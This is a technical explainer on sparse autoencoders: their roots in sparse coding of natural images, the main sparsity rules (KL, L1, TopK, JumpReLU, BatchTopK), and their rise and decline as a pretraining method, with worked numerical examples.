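# Sparse autoencoders: origins, decline and return for language models

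## What is a sparse autoencoder, and where did it come from?

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at once. It needs no labels, because the input is also the target. The idea comes from models of vision in the 1990s. In the late 2000s, researchers used sparse autoencoders to prepare deep networks for supervised training, then largely stopped using them. Since 2023, researchers have again been training them, now on the internal activations of language models, to look for directions that a person can interpret.

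### Encoder, decoder and code

The network has two parts. The encoder takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image patch, and computes a second list of numbers z, the code, with one entry for each hidden unit. The decoder turns the code back into a list of the same length as the input, the reconstruction x̂. In the commonest form each part is a single layer:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

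W and D are matrices of weights, b and c are constant offsets (biases), and σ is a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit has one column of D, which is a direction in the input space, and the set of columns is called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its unit's activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights together to lower the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², over many examples.

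An autoencoder is of interest for its code, since the input it reconstructs is already available. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee an interesting code. *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) points out that without some constraint, the network can simply copy its input. The older remedy was a bottleneck, a hidden layer smaller than the input. According to *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, a purely linear autoencoder with this bottleneck and squared error finds the same subspace as principal components analysis, the standard method for summarising data by their directions of greatest variance.

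An overcomplete autoencoder has more dictionary directions than the input has dimensions, so it can easily copy its input without learning anything about the data. For example, it could have two ReLU units for each pixel, one computing max(0, xᵢ) and the other max(0, −xᵢ), and a decoder that subtracts the second from the first. This reconstructs every input exactly, whether it is a photograph or random noise, but the code only restates the pixel values.

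Sparsity rules out this solution. The copying code has an active unit for every non-zero pixel, so a patch of 256 pixels activates about 256 of the 512 units. If training permits only ten active units, the decoder can add up only ten directions, and most conceivable inputs are not close to any such sum. Training can therefore keep the error low only by matching the dictionary's directions to patterns that recur in the data. Designers enforce sparsity by penalizing activity or by capping the number of active units.

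### Sparse coding of natural images

The idea for sparse autoencoders came from a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, whose model had a decoder and a dictionary but no trained encoder. Olshausen and Field, then psychologists at Cornell University, wanted to explain why simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to structure at one place, in one orientation and within one range of scales. They conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any one image, and that a code built to exploit this structure would come to resemble the cells.

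They treated an image patch x as a weighted sum of "basis functions", the columns of D in the notation above, and minimised a cost with two terms:

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparseness penalty weighted by λ, and the full version also divides each zᵢ by a scaling constant. For S they tried the absolute value |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²), with qualitatively similar results. All three give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in one unit than when it is spread across several. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their penalties are 1 and 1.41 with the absolute value, 0.69 and 0.81 with the logarithm, and −1.37 and −1.21 with the exponential.

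Learning alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and, for each image, search for the code z that minimises E.
2. Hold the codes fixed and move the dictionary a little way down the gradient of E, averaged over many images.

In the first step, a unit's activation rises with the match between its direction and the image, and falls with the overlap between that direction and those of other active units. When two directions could account for the same part of the image, the sparseness penalty favours the more effective one. The second step moves each direction slightly towards what the reconstruction missed while its unit was active. If nothing controlled the directions' lengths, they could grow while the activations shrank, which would lower the sparseness penalty without making the code any sparser. Olshausen and Field therefore adjusted the lengths so that every unit's activation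 kept the same variance.

They first tested the procedure on artificial images built from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. The main experiment used ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, filtered to even out the contribution of coarse and fine detail. The system learned 192 basis functions from 16×16-pixel patches of these photographs, starting from random values and settling after about 400,000 image presentations. The large majority were localised, oriented and selective for scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

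Olshausen and Field computed the 64 principal components of 8×8 image patches and found that they were not localised and that the vast majority resembled no known cortical receptive field. Images with the same amplitude spectrum but scrambled phases, which contain no edges, yielded components that looked identical. Principal component analysis uses only pairwise correlations between pixels, which do not capture edges.

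The code also became sparser. The average entropy of a coefficient, a measure of how unpredictable its value is, fell from 4.6 bits with the random starting functions to 4.0 bits with the learned ones. Kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20. The sparse search produced the initial 7 even with random functions, and learning accounted for the rise to 20. The squared error was 10% of the image variance. The match with simple cells was good but loose. The learned functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with roughly 1.5 and 2 in simple cells. The model did not explain other properties of these cells, such as selectivity for direction of motion.

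A dictionary of 192 directions for 256 pixels is not overcomplete by a simple count, but the algorithm also allows dictionaries with more directions than pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. The directions in such a dictionary overlap, so many codes can rebuild the same image, and sparsifying selects only the directions that the image needs. This makes the code no longer a purely linear function of the image, which Olshausen and Field suggested might explain mild non-linearities in the responses of real simple cells. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, also arrived at overcomplete dictionaries, but by treating the dictionary as a probabilistic model of the data.

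### Replacing the search with an encoder

Sparse coding takes a lot of computation because it has to run an iterative minimisation to find the code for each new image, even after training. *Representation Learning* describes sparse coding as a kind of autoencoder whose encoder is this minimisation. A sparse autoencoder replaces the minimisation with a trained function, which needs only one matrix multiplication and one non-linearity to encode a new input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work of fitting the encoder is done once and shared across all later inputs.

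The familiar ReLU encoder is in fact the first step of such a search. Consider sparse coding with non-negative activations and the absolute value as the sparseness cost:

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0

Iterative thresholding, a standard algorithm for this problem, alternates a small move down the gradient of the error with a correction for the penalty. The gradient of the error term is −Dᵀ(x − Dz). Start from the code with every unit at zero, where the gradient is simply −Dᵀx, and take a step of size η downhill, which gives ηDᵀx. The penalty then takes ηλ off every entry, and the non-negativity condition sets to zero whatever has fallen below it:

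z = max(0, η(Dᵀx − λ))

This is a ReLU encoder with weights W = ηDᵀ and a bias of −ηλ for every unit. Each unit takes the dot product of its direction with the input and outputs zero unless the result exceeds λ. Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, proved this for a step size of 1 to explain why Coates and Ng had classified images so well with such a crude encoder. The derivation explains the encoder's form, but a trained autoencoder can learn other values for W and b.

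The first designs did not trust the encoder that far. In 2006 Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, kept the search during training and taught an encoder to predict its outcome. Their cost, which they called an energy, has two terms:

½‖z − Wx‖² + ½‖x − Dz̄‖²

The first is the distance between the code z and the encoder's prediction of it. The second is the reconstruction error, where z̄ is the code after a "Sparsifying Logistic", an S-shaped function that maps each unit's value to between 0 and 1. Each unit's threshold follows a running average for that unit over past training examples, so the unit is active on few inputs (lifetime sparsity), regardless of the other units' activity.

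For each training patch, the encoder produces an initial code, and gradient descent adjusts it on both terms so that it rebuilds the patch while staying close to what the encoder can produce. The encoder and decoder weights then take one step to fit the improved code. The search for this code needs fewer iterations as the encoder improves, and averaged four after the first few thousand examples. On 100,000 natural image patches of 12×12 pixels, the system learned 200 filters in under half an hour on a 2 GHz processor. The filters were localised and oriented, much like those of 1996. The encoder's filters matched the decoder's almost exactly, up to a scale factor, as in the relation W = ηDᵀ given by the thresholding step. After training, Ranzato and colleagues used the encoder alone, without the search.

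Ranzato and colleagues had a practical reason for not training the whole model as an ordinary autoencoder. Putting a very large weight on the first term forces the code to equal the encoder's output, which removes the search over codes. Training is then plain backpropagation, in which the gradient of the error travels back through the decoder and the non-linearity to the encoder's weights. This failed because a sparse code keeps the logistic function on the flat ends of its curve nearly all the time. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the slope, so hardly any of it reached the encoder. The search over codes did not have the same problem, and Ranzato and colleagues suspected that the many free code values made the problem better conditioned. A ReLU has a slope of one wherever it is active, so later ReLU autoencoders could be trained without the search.

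Two years later Kavukcuoglu and colleagues kept the arrangement but replaced the logistic with an absolute-value penalty on the code. The review *Representation Learning* calls this method predictive sparse decomposition. According to the review, codes found by a full search are highly non-smooth functions of the input, and tying the code to an encoder helps by favouring codes that a smooth function can nearly compute.

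### What a single pass can miss

From the second step on, iterative thresholding compares each direction with x − Dz, the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained. If one unit already accounts for the input, little remains to activate competing units. This is usually called explaining away, and *Representation Learning* lists its absence among the weaknesses of autoencoders.

For example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is exactly the first direction, and λ = 0.1. One thresholding step of size 0.5 gives the code (0.45, 0.35), in which the second unit is nearly as active as the first only because its direction is similar. Running the search to convergence gives (0.9, 0).

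A trained encoder could solve this case, since with two directions in two dimensions it can learn the inverse of D, but an overcomplete dictionary has no inverse. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a limit on what a simple encoder can recover in the overcomplete case. The theorem assumes that the data come from N directions in a space of M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and that up to K directions can be active together, with K at least two. It also assumes conditions under which an ideal search would recover the true code. Under these assumptions, an encoder with one linear layer and one non-linearity cannot recover every such code, and its shortfall against the best code is called the amortisation gap.

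The proof, for a ReLU encoder without biases, is by contradiction. Suppose the encoder recovers every code. When the input is direction 1 alone, at strength 1, unit 1 must equal exactly 1 before the ReLU, and every other unit must be zero or below. The same holds for each other direction. When the input is directions 1 and 2 together, unit 1 must again equal 1. The values before the ReLU are linear in the input, so unit 1 equals 1 plus the contribution from direction 2, which must therefore be exactly zero. Repeating this for all pairs shows that each direction changes only its own unit. The responses before the ReLU therefore form an N×N identity matrix, which has rank N. But they are computed linearly from an input of only M dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed M, which is less than N.

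The theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that, when the codes are random, a one-layer encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right active units with high probability. They see no conflict, because their theorem shows only that a one-layer encoder gets some codes wrong. The argument does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that, in general, the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input.

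The gap appears in practice, at least on artificial data. With 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources at a time, O'Neill and colleagues measured how well each method's codes correlated with the true ones. Sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoder, and its dictionary was about 10% better. When they supplied the true dictionary, they got the best results by starting from the autoencoder's codes and refining them with a search for each input.

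How much this matters depends on what the code is for. Denil found that how well a code solved the sparse coding problem had surprisingly little to do with how well a classifier could use it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, running two of the search algorithms for many iterations even gave lower accuracy than stopping after one, though Denil had tuned the settings for a single step. But Coates and Ng found sparse coding clearly better than the alternatives on the same images when there were fewer than a thousand labelled examples per class. O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on activations from the language model GPT-2. A full search produced features no easier to interpret than the autoencoder's, while an encoder with one extra hidden layer did considerably better. They attributed the search's poor results to suboptimal training, and could not explain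 why the extra layer helped.

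## How do the KL, L1 and k-sparse constraints work?

An overcomplete autoencoder needs a rule that keeps its code sparse. A KL penalty holds each unit's average activity near a small target. An L1 penalty grows in proportion to the total activity on each input. A k-sparse rule keeps only the k most active units for each input, without using a penalty.

### The KL penalty

Ng, in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of Stanford lecture notes from 2011, used units with a logistic function, also called a sigmoid. A unit counts as active when its output is close to 1. Let ρ̂ᵢ be the average output of unit i over the whole training set. Ng wanted this average to be near a target ρ, for instance 0.05, and added a penalty for missing it:

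J = reconstruction error + weight decay + β Σ KL(ρ‖ρ̂ᵢ)

KL(ρ‖ρ̂ᵢ) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ᵢ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ᵢ))

Weight decay is a small penalty on the squared weights, and β sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The sparsity penalty is zero when a hidden unit's average activation equals the target, and it grows without limit as the average approaches 0 or 1. With a target of 0.05 and an average of 0.2, the divergence is about 0.094.

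In ordinary backpropagation, the error signal for a hidden unit is a weighted sum of the error signals at the outputs, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid. The KL penalty adds one term to the sum before that multiplication:

β(−ρ/ρ̂ᵢ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ᵢ))

For the unit with an average of 0.2, this term is 0.94β. Because it is positive, gradient descent makes the unit less active. For a unit that outputs 0.01 on every input, the term is −4.04β, so gradient descent makes the unit more active. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, but about −0.04β remains after multiplying by its slope. The penalty therefore also works against dead units, which are never active and so receive no training signal.

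The KL penalty depends on each hidden unit's average activation over the data, which makes training slower. Ng's procedure runs every training example through the encoder to compute these averages before it backpropagates on any of them. If the activations do not fit in memory, each example needs two forward passes.

Ng trained 100 units on 10×10-pixel patches of natural images, which were first whitened, or filtered to make neighbouring pixels less correlated. To see what each unit had learned, Ng computed the image that activates it most, among images of the same overall strength. The pixels of this image are proportional to the unit's encoder weights. The units had learned to detect edges at different positions and orientations, much as in the sparse coding experiments of 1996.

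The KL penalty enforces only lifetime sparsity, meaning a low average activity for each unit across inputs. If each of the 100 units is fully on for one input in 20 and off for the rest, every average matches the target of 0.05 and the penalty is zero. This holds even if all the units are on for the same input, which then has a code with 100 active units. The penalty is also zero if every unit outputs 0.05 on every input, so that no unit ever switches off. Makhzani and Frey raised this objection to penalties on average activity in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), and traced such penalties to a 2007 paper by Lee, Ekanadham and Ng.

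### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The L1 penalty is λ Σ|zᵢ|, the absolute-value version of the sparseness penalty in sparse coding. It acts on each input separately and needs no averages over the data, but it also weakens the units that should be active.

Take a dictionary of three directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and an input whose dot products with them are 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3. These are the pre-activations, the values that the units have before any sparsity rule applies. Let the cost be

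½‖x − x̂‖² + 0.5 Σ|zᵢ|

Because the directions do not overlap, each unit adds a separate term to the loss, ½(aᵢ − zᵢ)² + 0.5|zᵢ|, where aᵢ is its pre-activation. For positive zᵢ, the slope of this term is zᵢ − aᵢ + 0.5, which is zero at zᵢ = aᵢ − 0.5. For the third unit, aᵢ − 0.5 is negative, so its best value is zero and the best code is (1.5, 0.4, 0).

The penalty has switched off the weak third unit, as intended, but it has also taken 0.5 off each of the other two, an effect called shrinkage. Weaker active units lose a larger share of their activation, and the second unit loses more than half. The code (2.0, 0.9, 0) has the same active units but a squared error of only 0.09, compared with 0.59 for the L1 code. Lowering λ reduces shrinkage, but λ must be at least 0.3 to keep the third unit off, so the other two must each lose at least 0.3.

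As in sparse coding, designers also have to control the lengths of the dictionary directions. Otherwise, making every direction 10 times longer and every activation 10 times weaker would cut the L1 penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two remedies. Most designers hold every direction at length one. Another option is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, which gives λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ for non-negative activations. This sum stays the same under such rescaling, so the lengths can vary freely.

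### Keeping the k largest units

Makhzani and Frey dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active units directly. Their encoder has no weights of its own, but uses the transpose of the dictionary D. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute z = Dᵀx + b.
2. Keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + c and its squared error.
4. Backpropagate the error through the k remaining units only, and update the weights.

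In the example above, k = 2 gives (2.0, 0.9, 0). This keeps the same units as L1 but does not shrink their values. Selecting the k units is the only non-linear step. Once they are chosen, the reconstruction is a linear function of the input.

Makhzani and Frey derived the k-sparse autoencoder from a sparse coding algorithm called iterative thresholding with inversion. That algorithm chooses the k most promising units, finds the values for them that best reconstruct the input, and then revises the choice based on the part of the input not yet reconstructed. The k-sparse autoencoder chooses the units only once and replaces the exact calculation of their values with a single step of gradient descent. This makes it fast, but it cannot correct a wrong choice of units for a given input.

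After training, Makhzani and Frey widened the code slightly by keeping the αk largest units, with α at least 1 and chosen on validation data. They found that a classifier did slightly better with this code than with exactly k units.

The value of k also affects what the units learn. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, k = 100 produced very local features. With k = 40, the network had to reconstruct each digit from fewer units, and the features became longer pieces of pen stroke.

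Small values of k lead to dead units. If k is 15 from the start, a few units are selected in the first passes through the data, and each becomes tied to a group of similar training examples. Only selected units receive a gradient, so these units improve and are selected again, while the others don't change. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting at k = 100, which gave all the units a good chance of selection. They lowered k linearly to 15 over the first half of training and kept it there for the rest.

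### When are the k largest units the right ones?

Because the encoder makes a single pass, overlap between directions can still put the wrong units among the top k. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which it does not. Suppose that x = Dz exactly, that every direction has length one, and that z has k positive entries, the largest being z₁ and the smallest z_k. Let μ be the largest overlap in the dictionary, meaning the largest absolute dot product between two different directions. Then the k largest entries of Dᵀx belong to the right units if

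kμ ≤ z_k/(2z₁)

For k = 5 and five equally strong units, the right-hand side is ½, so the overlap μ must be at most 0.1. If each unit has strength 1, the pre-activation of a correct unit is 1 plus the contributions of the other four. Each of these can subtract at most 0.1, so the total is at least 0.6. A wrong unit receives at most 0.1 from each of the five, or 0.5 in total. Every correct unit therefore has a higher pre-activation than every wrong one, as the theorem guarantees. If the strongest unit is four times as strong as the weakest, the same guarantee requires μ to be at most 0.025.

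Makhzani and Frey then argued that a trained dictionary must have low overlap. They reasoned that as training drives the reconstruction error towards zero, the selection must be finding the right units, so the overlap must be small enough to meet the theorem's condition. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so successful selection does not show that the overlap is low. For example, when k = 1, the condition requires μ to be at most 0.5. If μ is 0.8, the correct unit has a pre-activation of z₁ and every other unit has at most 0.8z₁, so the selection is still always right. A dictionary can also rebuild its inputs well with units other than the ones that generated the data.

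### Gated and JumpReLU: choosing units without shrinking them

The k-sparse rule avoids shrinkage because it selects which units are active without changing their values. Two designs from 2024 do the same with a threshold for each unit, so the number of active units can vary by input.

The Gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan and several of the same colleagues introduced, computes separately which units are active and how strong they are. Its original form still has an L1 penalty, plus an auxiliary term in the cost to train the parts that would otherwise get no suitable gradient. When the two computations share their weights, the Gated encoder is equivalent to a simpler function, the JumpReLU:

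JumpReLU(a) = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise

A ReLU encoder can switch off a weakly responding unit only by lowering its bias, which also lowers the unit's activation whenever it should be on. A JumpReLU sets pre-activations below a threshold θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With θ = 0.5, the pre-activations (2.0, 0.9, 0.3) become (2.0, 0.9, 0).

*Jumping Ahead* pairs this function with a penalty of λ times the number of active units (often called L0), regardless of how strongly they activate. This penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, but it makes the thresholds hard to train. A small change in θ usually switches no unit on or off for a given input, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero.

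Rajamanoharan and colleagues got round this by using the average loss over all inputs, which changes smoothly with θ. Raising a unit's threshold slightly will switch the unit off for inputs whose pre-activation was just above it. For each of these inputs, the penalty falls by λ, but the reconstruction error may increase. The threshold should therefore rise if the average increase in error is less than λ, and fall if it is more. Training estimates this average from inputs whose pre-activations lie in a narrow window around the threshold. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window makes it biased. The other weights receive no gradient from the penalty, so training adjusts them only to reduce the reconstruction error.

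Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on activations from three layers of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 units each. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU always rebuilt the activations more accurately than Gated. It was at least as accurate as TopK (the current name for the k-sparse rule), and often slightly more accurate. It also takes less compute to train than TopK, which has to partly sort the units for each input. However, more units were active on over 10% of tokens (words or word pieces) in JumpReLU and TopK than in Gated. These units were harder to interpret, but made up less than 0.06% of the total.

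### TopK at large scale

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought back the k-sparse rule at OpenAI mainly to control sparsity directly. With TopK, a researcher who wants 50 active units sets k to 50, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to train with several values of λ and see how many active units each one gives. TopK also makes autoencoders easier to compare, since they can all have exactly the same number of active units. Unlike Makhzani and Frey, Gao and colleagues gave the encoder its own weights.

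With 32,768 units, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity, and about the same error as Gated. At 128 active units per input, its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues also replaced the language model's original activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. TopK's advantage was larger by this measure than by reconstruction error.

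To find out how much of the difference between ReLU and TopK autoencoders came from shrinkage, researchers kept each trained dictionary and its choice of active units, then searched for the activations that would best rebuild the input. For the ReLU autoencoders, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected if L1 had shrunk the encoder's activations. TopK showed no such bias and needed smaller corrections. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap, so TopK must also have learned a better dictionary or chosen better units.

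Dead units remained a problem, and a bigger one in larger autoencoders. Gao and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of units died. They used two remedies:

- They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each unit initially responded to its own dictionary direction.
- They added a second loss, in which the dead units with the highest pre-activations try to rebuild whatever the active units have missed. This gives dead units a gradient even though the main selection never picks them.

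With both in place, only 7% of the units were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million units and was trained on activations from GPT-4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to reset dead units periodically in the original version of their Gated autoencoder, but this became unnecessary when they switched to the L1 penalty that accounts for the directions' lengths.

A TopK autoencoder also becomes tuned to the k it was trained with. Gao and colleagues varied k after training and found that the error kept falling slightly beyond the original value, which is consistent with the benefit Makhzani and Frey saw from αk units. At even larger k, the error rose substantially. Adding a second reconstruction loss at 4k, with an eighth of the weight, corrected this but made results at k itself slightly worse.

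### BatchTopK: varying the number of units

TopK uses exactly k units for every input, however simple or complex. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of units per input. In 2024, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK, which does this by keeping the Bk largest activations across a batch of B inputs.

For example, suppose k is 2 and the batch contains the earlier input and a second one with pre-activations (1.2, 1.1, 1.0). TopK keeps two units for each input. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six values, which are 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so the first input gets one unit and the second gets three. If the directions are at right angles, the total squared error is 1.09 with TopK and 0.90 with BatchTopK.

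With BatchTopK, the code for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch. This would be awkward in use, so after training, BatchTopK replaces the selection with a fixed threshold estimated from the data. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that BatchTopK rebuilt activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had mixed results on how well the language model still predicted text.

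### The cost of a wrong k

BatchTopK still needs a value for the average k, and nobody knows how many features are active in a language model. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when k is wrong, using artificial data whose active features they knew. They generated inputs from 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs contained three active features and half contained 20. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 units and counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, where 1 means an identical direction.

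| k | Recovered at similarity 0.9 | Recovered at similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |

At the stricter threshold, recovery fell sharply as soon as k exceeded the largest number of features in any input. The last column shows that the autoencoders still learned most of the features, but less exactly. Spare units probably weaken the pressure on each direction to match a single feature. At k = 50, there are more active units than dimensions, so even directions that match no feature could rebuild most inputs. Chen and colleagues didn't test values of k below 20, so the test shows only the effect of setting k too high.

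Their own method, Group Bias Adaptation, returns to lifetime sparsity. As in Ng's notes, each unit has a target, but here the target is how often the unit is active, and it differs between groups of units. Training lowers the bias of units that are active too often and raises the bias of units that are rarely active. With targets from 0.1% to 50% of inputs, the method recovered every feature at the 0.9 threshold. Each feature occurred in about 9% of inputs, and when the targets covered only 0.1% to 1%, recovery fell to 3.9%. The method therefore requires a guess about frequencies instead of k, but a wide range of targets makes that guess easier to get right.

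Results from real language models also show a drawback to raising k. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) scores the fidelity and stability of TopK autoencoders out of 100. On Gemma 2 2B, raising k from 20 to 50 improved fidelity from 79.6 to 88.7 but cut stability from 84.9 to 39.3. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, fidelity rose from 78.7 to 87.4 and stability fell from 93.4 to 49.3.

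## What did sparse autoencoders do for pretraining, and why were they dropped?

For several years after 2006, researchers used sparse autoencoders mainly to choose the starting weights of deep networks. Supervised training then adjusted those weights using labelled examples. Within about a decade, researchers had largely stopped doing this for image networks, because networks that started from random weights performed as well.

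### Training one layer at a time

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe the method, layer-wise pretraining, in a textbook chapter called *Representation Learning*, which is a different work from the 2012 review of that name. It has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder with one hidden layer, or a similar model, on unlabelled inputs.
2. Keep the encoder, leave its weights fixed, and compute the code for every input.
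3. Train another autoencoder to reconstruct these codes, and repeat for as many layers as the network needs.
4. Stack the encoders, put a classifier on top, and train on labelled examples. Researchers call this fine-tuning when it adjusts the encoders as well as the classifier.

Deep networks seemed to need layer-wise pretraining because training them from random weights often went badly. Each sigmoid layer multiplies the gradient by a slope of at most 0.25, so over four layers the slopes alone cut it to 0.4% or less of its original size. An autoencoder with one hidden layer largely avoids this problem. Before 2006, researchers thought they could train deep networks only if they were recurrent, reusing the same weights at successive steps, or convolutional, applying the same small filters across an image. Layer-wise pretraining was the first method that also worked for fully connected networks,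 where each unit receives input from the whole layer below.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, noted that the best supervised results of the time usually involved pretraining, and ran simulations to find out why. Their evidence favoured regularisation: pretraining steered the network towards solutions that work better on new data. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, pretrained networks consistently ended up in one region of the space of possible functions, while networks without pretraining ended up in a separate, larger region. Pretraining helped the deepest networks most. However, these experiments predate the common use of rectified units (ReLUs) and other modern training techniques.

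### Handwritten digits

Ranzato and colleagues tested their sparse model on MNIST by using it to initialize only the first layer of a convolutional network. They trained 50 units on 5×5-pixel patches of the digits and copied the encoder's filters into that layer. They kept the layer fixed for the first ten passes through the data, then trained it with the rest of the network. The table gives the test errors.

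| Training images | Random first layer | Sparse first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| 60,000 | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

The sparse filters helped every time, but they reduced the number of errors by only 10 to 12 on the 10,000 test digits. The error of 0.39% was the lowest published for MNIST, though Ranzato and colleagues acknowledged that it was not statistically different from the earlier record of 0.40%. Network size mattered at least as much as the filters. When trained on the original 60,000 images, an older, smaller network with a similar design had an error of 0.95%, compared with 0.70% for the larger one with random weights.

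### A face detector without labels

Six years later, in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a far larger sparse autoencoder, with nine layers and a billion connections. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million frames of 200×200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect something as complex as a face without labels.

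The network repeats three operations three times. A layer of linear filters responds to small regions of its input, a pooling layer combines neighbouring filters, and a third layer evens out local contrast. Each pooling unit outputs the square root of the sum of its inputs' squares. The sparsity penalty acts on these pooled groups instead of on single units:

λ Σⱼ √(ε + Σ zᵢ²)

The inner sum runs over the units in group j, and ε is a small constant. The formula omits the pooling weights, which are fixed and equal. If a group has two units, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a penalty of about λ, whereas an L1 penalty is higher for the second. The group penalty therefore discourages activity in many groups, but not in several units of the same group. This encourages similar features to share a group, so the pooled output changes little when, for instance, an edge moves slightly and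 a neighbouring filter responds instead.

Le and colleagues trained all the layers together on the sum of the three stages' losses, so this was not strictly layer-wise pretraining.

They then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, and the best unit in the same network before training scored 67%. The best of 100,000 filters, each a random patch from the training images, scored 74%.

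When Le and colleagues removed images with faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best random filter. The detector therefore depended on having seen faces, although they were unlabelled. The original detector was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the test images, and choosing the best unit and threshold on those images probably inflated its score, though the random filters had the same advantage. Other units detected cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

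Le and colleagues pretrained the network on YouTube and ImageNet images, then added classifiers and fine-tuned everything on labelled ImageNet photographs to recognise objects. With 22,000 categories, it reached an accuracy of 15.8%, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system they knew of. The same network without pretraining reached 13.6%, so pretraining accounted for 2.2 of the 6.5 points gained, and the rest of the system accounted for the other 4.3. On an older version with 10,000 categories, pretraining raised accuracy from 16.1%, slightly below the previous best of 16.7%, to 19.2%.

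### Clustering and random patches

By then, two studies from Ng's group at Stanford had cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a way to learn image features. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared several algorithms under equal conditions. Each learned 1,600 features from 6×6-pixel patches. The system applied these features at every position in an image, summed the results in each quadrant, and passed the totals to a linear classifier.

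On CIFAR-10, a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on average activity, like the one in Ng's notes, scored 73.4%. K-means, a clustering algorithm that represents data by a set of typical examples called centres, scored 77.9% with a soft encoding. Each feature in this encoding measures how much closer a patch is to one centre than to the centres on average, and is zero if the patch is further away. About half the features are active on any patch. With the usual hard encoding, the sparsest of the three codes because only the nearest centre is active, K-means scored 68.6%.

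The number and density of features mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Applying the features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and applying them at every fourth pixel lowered it by at least 5. More features generally helped every algorithm, and K-means with 4,000 features reached 79.6% accuracy, the best published result at the time. K-means was also fast and required tuning only the number of clusters, while the autoencoder's weight decay, target activity and other settings all had to be tuned.

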